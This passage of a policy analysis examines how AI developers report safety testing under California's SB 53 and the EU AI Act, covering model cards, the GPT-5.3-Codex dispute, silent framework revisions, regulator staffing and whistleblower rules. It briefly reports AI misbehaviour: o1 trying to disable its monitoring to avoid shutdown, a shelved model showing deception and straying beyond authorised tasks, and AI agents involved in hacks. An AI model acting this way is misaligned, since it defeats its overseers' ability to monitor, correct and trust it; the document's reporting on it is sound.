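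Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different weakness. It compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts had answered a harder version of the test. Even so, Google's chart showed that Gemini had improved but not that it was now roughly as good as specialists.

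Some errors leave no trace in the published text. METR discovered that Anthropic had misdescribed its staff survey only by writing to the company.

### How much the reports contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that produce a score. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, the grading method, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty in the score, the performance of human experts, and what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The standard covers only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a bad test.

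Reed and colleagues applied it to the cards for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were among the most detailed of their time. Two researchers graded most of the tests independently, and the group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Their totals cover 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives. Eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No card gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have proved the company wrong.

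Those totals combine the best parts of three documents, and the reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. For the best-reported test in each of the other two cards, the count was 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three cards predate SB 53, so newer ones may do better.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. The companies usually published their evaluation results but said little about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it.

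Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Many of the indicators concern training data, energy use and economic effects, so a company's total score is a poor guide to how well it reports safety tests.

Missing details are common outside safety testing too. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* collects results from general AI benchmarks, and 78 per cent of those results lack at least one detail of the set-up.

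### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI had promised not to release a model at that level without safeguards. Fortune (2026) listed several that the company had put in place, including automated monitoring and a scheme that limits advanced capabilities to trusted users.

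These measures are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against the model itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires extra protection at the high level in case a model acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. If OpenAI broke its own framework, it also broke SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks.

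OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote in the system card published with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so did not need the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the same documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

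Publication worked well up to this point. Within days of the release, critics could compare the framework with the card and identify the safeguards they thought were missing, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation of the framework in public.

The model's autonomy was harder to judge from outside. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertised the new model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". That phrase doesn't establish how autonomous the model is, because the card describes a user who can steer it as it works, and a long task might last an hour or a week.

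The critics have the better argument about procedure. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, so OpenAI could have clarified the condition in its framework before the release. The published documents don't show whether the missing safeguards made the model more dangerous.

In February the office of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors often take this position, but it meant that readers could see the whole argument and still not know whether anyone with the power to act was following it.

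Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The group argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

### When the promises change

Critics can hold a company to its framework only if they know what it used to contain. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu then compared the changes with what each company had published about the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

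xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. For 64 per cent of them, a reader of the company's account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. About half of those changes got a partial mention, such as a line saying that the company had revised its safeguard requirements. The company had not mentioned the rest at all.

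| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
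| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

When companies weakened or deleted a commitment, they failed to announce the change clearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when they strengthened one. Google DeepMind's announcement of one revision described its capability levels as "sharpened", but the company had removed the numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up research. The earlier version referred to a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the revised version mentioned only "historical rates".

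Of the existing commitments that changed, 75 per cent became weaker or disappeared. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall.

Zhu's study is the closest thing to a study of compliance with SB 53, but it does not show that anyone broke the law, because the act requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change, but not to list every altered promise. Zhu found no improvement after the act took effect on 1 January 2026. The share of changes not clearly announced was 60 per cent in the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused.

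The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain because Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions alone, and the only independent checks came from AI models. Their judgements often differed on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but using them would have moved the main figures by only a few percentage points.

Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit to the document, would also work. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but did not publish one for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

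### Comparing companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts awarded the grades and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33. Almost none of the companies had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations, and none had run a controlled trial of whether their flagship model helps people cause harm.

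Rankings like this could improve behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that comparison shows lagging companies what is feasible, helps investors assess their exposure, and warns firms that build on a model about risks they may inherit. Reed and colleagues found many practices that companies could copy from rivals. For example, Google's card gave the uncertainty in its virology score but no human comparison, while the OpenAI and Anthropic cards gave a human comparison but not the uncertainty.

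Some evidence suggests that companies respond to public scrutiny. When the Stanford-led team behind the transparency index asked developers for reports in 2024, the developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The effect may be fading, because only 30 per cent of the companies it contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

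Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open. Their customers may ask harder questions, or the companies may have fewer valuable secrets to protect. Neither index measures whether customers chose a different model because of a score.

Both indexes also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims, has to assume official reports are true, and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company might therefore raise its grade by documenting its work better without making its models any safer.

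### What policymakers learn

Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco and oil industries to show what can happen when companies know more than the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American warning label, required in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually made much of the companies' evidence public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

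Oil companies had similar warnings. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly dismissed such projections as speculative.

The oil case is a better argument for publication than the tobacco case, because the oil companies had unusually good forecasts when governments could have used them. Independent scientists had already published strong evidence of tobacco's harms in the 1950s, and the industry still delayed regulation by casting doubt on it. Publishing the tobacco companies' own research would have made casting doubt harder, but Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough without independent verification.

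They also stress that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. One important difference is that AI developers have published some alarming results about their own products. OpenAI disclosed in its card for o1 that the model had tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of tests in which it believed it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The California experts cited this result when they argued that governments need to know about risks from models used inside companies, and SB 53 later required frameworks to cover internal use. The result may have had only a small influence on the law, but this is how publication is supposed to help policymakers.

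Publication still leaves the public without much of the information it needs. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but does not know how common serious incidents are. It also warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure.

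### Objections and replies

An accurate summary can still mislead. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if a company tests a model only with its safeguards on, the model will look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets round them. They compare this risk with the drug company Merck obscuring worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A detailed reporting standard helps by requiring a company to state which safeguards were active and how many times it ran the test, but it won't reveal a test that the company doesn't report at all.

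Publication might also discourage testing. Even one bad result may bring a company headlines and lawsuits, and a company that runs no tests avoids that risk. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule about training data if the penalty is smaller than the cost of the copyright or privacy claims that disclosure would invite. The same calculation could apply to a test result that proves a company knew its model was dangerous.

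The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives companies a similar reason to keep their frameworks vague. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Fear of scrutiny may be one reason, but some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, which suggests they were at least as worried about falling behind.

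Bommasani and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that openness can protect a careful company in court, because the company can show what it did to prevent harm. This doesn't help a company whose results are bad. A law setting minimum tests and thresholds would be more reliable, because companies could not then avoid scrutiny by testing or promising less.

Most of the missing information is harmless, such as sample sizes and average scores, and only a small part could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for details withheld in this way, so withholding them did not lower the grades.

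Most people can't judge a benchmark. Even a biologist might have concluded from the two scores of 59 per cent that o3 was no better than o1. Publication can still work if a few competent people read the report and explain it to everyone else, as SecureBio and the Midas Project did. Companies can make this easier by stating what a test is for, how uncertain the result is and where it might be wrong, as the Canadian government asks evaluators to do in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

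Readers who rely on such intermediaries lose some detail. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade combines safety tests with matters such as privacy, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. A hospital choosing between two models could not tell from that grade alone which one gives more help with dangerous biology.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

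The public therefore learned about the problem from journalists and a company official. Because OpenAI never deployed the model, SB 53 did not require a transparency report on it. Readers can't learn from such brief statements how often the model deceived people, under what conditions, or how far it was from the standard. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders would need the test results to judge how strict those requirements are.

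Leaving such results unpublished is defensible, because no customer can use a shelved model and a company that expects bad publicity for stopping a release might be less willing to stop the next one. But staff and automated agents may already have used the model inside the company. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI completed external testing of one model only after a period of broad internal use, and that no other company it graded had disclosed as much about the timing. An unreleased model also took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

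Other developers could also benefit from the findings, since they train their models in similar ways and might have the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessments for that model, but OpenAI does not have to explain whether it fixed the faults in GPT-6.1 or started again from a different version.

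## What does confidential reporting achieve, and where does it fall short?

A confidential report can include details that would be dangerous or damaging to publish, and the officials who read it can ask for more. But confidential reporting works only if those officials have the staff, powers and independence to use what they learn, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. The EU AI Office's safety unit, for example, has about 40 people, while the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted it to have 100.

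### The case for telling only the regulator

Some findings are unsafe to publish. A virologist working for a regulator could read the imagined model's answers about growing a dangerous virus and judge whether the instructions would work. For this to help, the regulator must receive the answers, have access to a virologist, keep the file secure and be able to act on the virologist's conclusion. The EU's Code meets the first condition because its Model Reports include test methods and sample transcripts. California's law does not meet it for released models, because the state receives no more about them than the public does.

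Developers' best argument for confidential reporting is that it makes them more candid. If a rival's sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer might read a staff scientist's written doubts, the company's lawyers will remove those doubts first. This holds only if the report stays private and the company fears rivals and plaintiffs more than it fears the regulator.

A developer that reports confidentially can still face lawsuits and penalties. A state may exempt its copy of a report from public-records requests, but that does not normally stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's copy in a lawsuit. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or order its model off the market, which is worse than most things a rival could do. Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code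 contains no promise that the office will ignore the facts in the report.

Officials can also ask follow-up questions. In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company could ignore the same questions from a journalist.

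Follow-up questions help only if somebody notices what is missing, the company has to answer, and the answer arrives in time to affect a decision. The AI Office can require companies to answer, but California's Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the assessments behind the summaries it receives on internal use.

Officials can also argue that private channels give them earlier warning. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the public knew (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). An office that reads every company's reports might also notice the same odd behaviour in three models whose developers each think it is a fluke.

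### Aviation: frank reports to an agency that can't punish

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and their plane hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a reporting programme that offered limited immunity. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over receiving and analysing the reports.

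Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA an account of a mistake they made or saw. Analysts may call the sender for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name, and may add the account to a public database. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the FAA normally waives any penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

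NASA has received more than two million confidential reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. It is weaker evidence that secrecy alone would persuade them, because pilots also get immunity and report to a neutral body. NASA also warns that the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common the hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

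The comparison with AI fails in an important respect, because NASA publishes what happened without naming who made the mistake, whereas the AI Office knows which company is reporting and does not publish most of what happened. The office both receives reports and punishes companies, as the FAA did in the programme that pilots distrusted. Removing companies' names from reports would achieve little in an industry with so few developers. American aviation has also never had to rely on confidential reporting alone, because investigators publish a long report naming the airline when an airliner crashes.

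In AI, an outside evaluator such as METR probably comes closest to playing NASA's role in aviation safety reporting. METR learned from Anthropic's private answers that an experiment had been badly designed, and it could not fine the company for it.

### Banking: secret ratings and published stress tests

American bank examiners can punish the banks that give them confidential information. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and then overall. The bank learns its ratings but may not disclose them, mainly because a published 4 could start a run, in which depositors withdraw their money so quickly that a bank that might have recovered fails.

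Bank examiners find things that outsiders miss. The economists Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery and colleagues showed in 2001 that examiners' ratings contained information about banks' condition that bond prices took months to reflect.

Bank supervisors can find problems more easily than they can get banks to fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The public could read about the supervisory findings only when the review came out, seven weeks after the collapse.

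The Federal Reserve does publish each large bank's stress test results, which estimate how much the bank would lose in a severe recession. The first results, released in May 2009 during a financial crisis, showed that ten of 19 banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. No run followed, and Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later called the exercise a turning point in the crisis. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. The results might have done more harm if the government had not promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise from private investors.

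| System | Who produces the finding | Who sees it in full | What the public sees | Can the recipient punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | The person who made or saw the mistake | NASA | Many of the accounts, without names | No |
| US bank ratings | Examiners | The bank and its regulators | Nothing | Yes |
| US stress tests | The Federal Reserve, from banks' data | The Federal Reserve | Each bank's results, by name | Yes |
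| EU Model Reports | The developer | AI Office | A summary, for some models | Yes |

The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret is that bad publicity can destroy a bank that might otherwise have survived. That argument doesn't apply to most AI test results, because bad publicity doesn't make a model more dangerous. A developer may lose customers over a poor score, but customers who leave because a product is unsafe are responding sensibly.

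The Federal Reserve also puts every bank through the same hypothetical recession, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions it has little power over, and that it misses the decisions behind test results, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper is right about comparability, but the second point seems overstated for signatories of the Code, who must justify accepting a model's risks. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind test results, which would make them visible without dictating them.

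### Do regulators have enough staff?

Published counts of the AI Office's safety staff differ slightly. Stan (2026) reported a team of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, shortly before the enforcement powers began. Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office...*.

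The Code's chairs endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people combined in August, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across both in 2027. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people.

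Forty people may be enough to read the reports. The chairs assumed that the rules for the most advanced models would cover only five to 15 companies, which leaves roughly three to eight officials per company. Checking the reports takes far more work. An official can spot a suspicious result in a day, but repeating a trial with 400 volunteers would take months and require a laboratory. The same officials also have to handle incidents, prepare formal requests and test models themselves. The chairs wrote that urgent deadlines already kept staff so busy that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

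Money is part of the difficulty. The chairs cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates, hires quickly and sends recruiters to California. It has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it has no regulation to enforce. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the developers. That would improve access, but the EU would still have to recruit the staff.

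Safety groups have accepted a good deal of confidentiality, and their best argument is that it must come with verification. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also signed by the researcher Stuart Russell, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk's summary says the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about things like computing power and test results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

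The American state offices are further behind. Ganz and Koch wrote in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that AI expertise in California's government "barely exists", although the Attorney General had announced plans to hire an expert. New York's new office made its first full-time hire only in September. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's Office of Emergency Services also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law. Even with expert staff, if a company truthfully reported an alarming risk from internal use, the state might understand the danger and still be unable to do much about it.

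### When regulators get too close, or get hacked

A regulator that depends on voluntary disclosure has a reason to keep companies happy, and a disclosure scheme can end up protecting a company that is still breaking the rules. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It did so under a scheme that spares airlines a penalty if they report and fix their own violations. The scheme required the airline to stop the violation at once, but an FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying for days, and several turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008, and the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the supervisor's overly close relationship with the airline.

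There is no evidence of anything similar at the AI Office, but some of the same conditions exist there. The Office supervises few companies and prefers dialogue to formal demands. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, which was partly unavoidable because its powers had not yet taken effect. Hiring from the companies would improve the Office's expertise but might also make it more inclined to agree with them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

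Regulators can also be hacked, which can weaken the frankness that confidentiality is supposed to encourage. In 2024 hackers got into an American government system that held security plans for high-risk chemical plants, though officials found no evidence that they had taken any. In 2025 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on the information they shared electronically with the regulator.

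The AI Office is an attractive target for spies because it holds details of several rival developers' security measures and development plans. A spy who broke into it could learn how to steal models from several companies rather than one. The Code does not require companies to send it their model weights, which limits the damage a breach could do.

### Evidence that nobody can challenge

Open-government advocates make a different objection, that citizens can't judge whether officials acted sensibly without knowing what the officials knew. This would apply even to a well-staffed and perfectly secure regulator. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Americans could at least read the supervisors' findings and ask why nobody had enforced them. A regulator that ignored a warning about an AI model might never have to explain itself unless the model caused a disaster.

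Secret evidence is also more likely to be wrong, because fewer people can correct it. SecureBio could correct o3's virology score partly because OpenAI had published the format of its questions. If OpenAI had sent the format only to the AI Office, one of about 40 people would have had to notice the problem.

Secrecy can hurt companies too. For years the Federal Reserve published stress-test results but not the full models that produced them, to keep banks from tailoring their portfolios to the test. Banks objected that they couldn't contest results they couldn't reproduce, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models. AI developers could face the same difficulty if a government restricted a model based on the government's own secret tests. Outsiders still know little about the evidence that led to Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models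 in June.

### What insiders can report

An employee who knows that a confidential report is false can correct it without publishing anything. LawAI explains that California protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, including a misleading statement or an incident the company failed to report. If a danger breaks no law, only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report it. The danger must also meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so a likely accident with 49 casualties would not qualify. LawAI also notes that the protections exclude contractors, whom developers often hire to test safety.

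California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee can also sue for damages, and the law makes it easier than usual to prove retaliation. Tech Policy Press's *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the act's many qualifications will make such cases long and expensive.

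Earlier drafts of the bill also protected contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments in the first week of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording, saying that broad protection would let more people use it unfairly and expose companies' trade secrets. Scott Wiener called the protection a "very bold new step" because it covered dangers that did not violate the law. The newspaper replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already covered such dangers, and protected contractors too.

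Its investigation is too pessimistic in describing the act as protecting hardly anyone who warns of harm before it occurs, because an eligible employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" before anyone is hurt. *More on SB 53*, a commentary from the opposite side, argues that the provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant whistleblower protections.

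New York relies on its general law, which LawAI considers broader because it covers contractors and significant harm to even one person. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

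The EU's channel is open to more people. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from anyone professionally connected to a developer. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors and shareholders among those who can use it. Officials can send questions to an anonymous inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

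Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain that it protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship, and that it may not cover risks from models a company uses only internally. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract could use the reporting tool but would probably have to rely on anonymity for protection. Unlike SB 53, the directive lets a whistleblower go public if the authorities fail to respond properly within the deadline, or at once if there is an imminent danger to the public.

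Legal protection for whistleblowers is little use if nobody acts on their reports. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections. In an AIWI survey, every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch, who cite the survey, do not give the number of respondents, and Koch founded AIWI, so the result is best read as a sign of distrust among people already worried about the subject.

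### Legislators, courts and auditors

Legislators can question a regulator in public about what it has learned in private. Virkkunen gave the staffing figures in answer to a parliamentary question, and a hearing in California revealed the state's view that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. But lawmakers have to know about an issue before they can ask about it. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of that breach from a blog post, while the Commission official said the companies had told the Commission first. Both could be right if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

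Companies can also refuse to talk to lawmakers. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The AI Act gives members no right to read a Model Report. Some parliaments let a small committee read secret intelligence files and report its conclusions. A similar committee could read Model Reports, although each extra reader would increase the risk of a leak.

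Court review mostly protects the companies. A developer can appeal a Commission fine to the Court of Justice, whose judges can examine confidential evidence. But if the AI Office accepts a weak safety argument and does nothing, there may be no decision for anyone to challenge. A member of the public can then only request documents or complain to the Ombudsman.

Auditors can look for the cases in which nothing happened. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis. These audits examine the company, but somebody also has to examine the regulator, as the inspector general did with the FAA after the Southwest case. The European Court of Auditors, which reviews the Commission's work, could take a sample of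 Model Reports and check how long officials took to read them, which doubts they raised and whether the companies resolved them. It could publish those findings without revealing hazardous details, such as how to grow a virus.

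## Could one full report serve both regulators and the public?

A developer could write one complete report on each model, give the regulator all of it, and give other readers shorter versions. Most parts of such a system already exist, but they are spread across the EU, three American states and a few private contracts. The main missing part is an independent check of what the developer cuts from the public version, and no frontier AI law now in force requires such a check.

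### How the tiers would work

The developer would write the report in separable parts, and the regulator would read all of them. Vetted experts, such as virologists with security clearances, would read the methods and results in their field but not the measures that protect the model from theft. The public would read the conclusions, scores, sample sizes and known weaknesses. An independent reviewer would then compare the versions and publish a statement on whether the cuts were justified and whether the missing text would change what a reader concludes.

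In the imagined trial, 200 beginners used a model and another 200 used only a search engine. The public version would include both success rates and the group sizes, so a statistician could see that the model might be over the company's threshold. A cleared virologist could also judge whether the laboratory tasks resembled the work of growing a dangerous virus. Only the regulator would receive the method for switching off the safeguards. The independent checker might report that the company had cut 30 pages of laboratory detail but had cut nothing that would make the result look less certain.

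EU food law already works much like this. Since March 2021, a company that wants approval for a genetically modified crop has had to justify each request for secrecy and supply a public version of its studies. The European Food Safety Authority publishes that version and decides whether the requests are valid. It can release even confidential information if it forms part of the authority's conclusions about foreseeable health effects. The EU adopted these rules after a petition on the weedkiller glyphosate, signed by more than a million people, objected to regulators' reliance on industry studies. An AI law could copy the rule on health effects, so that a developer could keep a method secret but not the conclusion that its model is dangerous.

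| Part of the design | Closest existing version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete report for the regulator | EU Model Report | Models that never reach the EU market |
| Fuller version for vetted experts | Documents that the AI Office demands at its Scientific Panel's request; developers' contracts with evaluators | A regular right to read the reports |
| Public version | System card | A duty to include methods and sample sizes |
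| Independent check of the cuts | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports; Illinois auditors from 2028 | A duty to judge whether readers needed the missing text |

California is setting up systems to approve AI verifiers and register AI auditors, but it doesn't yet require anyone to use them. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a completed audit will be relevant to the company's liability but won't settle it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but it doesn't require developers to hire one.

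The main objection to the tiers is that every extra reader could leak the report. Giving each reader only the relevant parts helps, since a virologist doesn't need the security plans. The Illinois rule that lets a developer make auditors read sensitive material on its premises also helps. Keeping the checker independent is a harder problem if the developer chooses and pays the checker.

### One set of documents for several laws

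Under current rules, a developer could in principle satisfy California, New York and the EU by publishing one long, unredacted document. California and New York accept a system card as the transparency report. Measure 7.7 of the EU Code lets a company deliver its Model Report through "a publicly accessible link" or a secure channel, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code.

No developer is likely to publish its full Model Report, because the report lists every security measure and describes six months of development plans. A developer could more realistically publish the main report and send the AI Office the link with a confidential annex. Measure 7.7 doesn't seem to rule this out. The Code also lets a company supply outside evaluators' reports as links, while the evaluators still decide whether to publish them.

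Companies can also combine their frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a single framework intended to meet both the Code and SB 53, with a key showing which law each part comes from. The August 2025 version predated SB 53, and METR's November revision added a section on reports about the risks of internal use, which the Code does not require. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules, and says it does not consider the template sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

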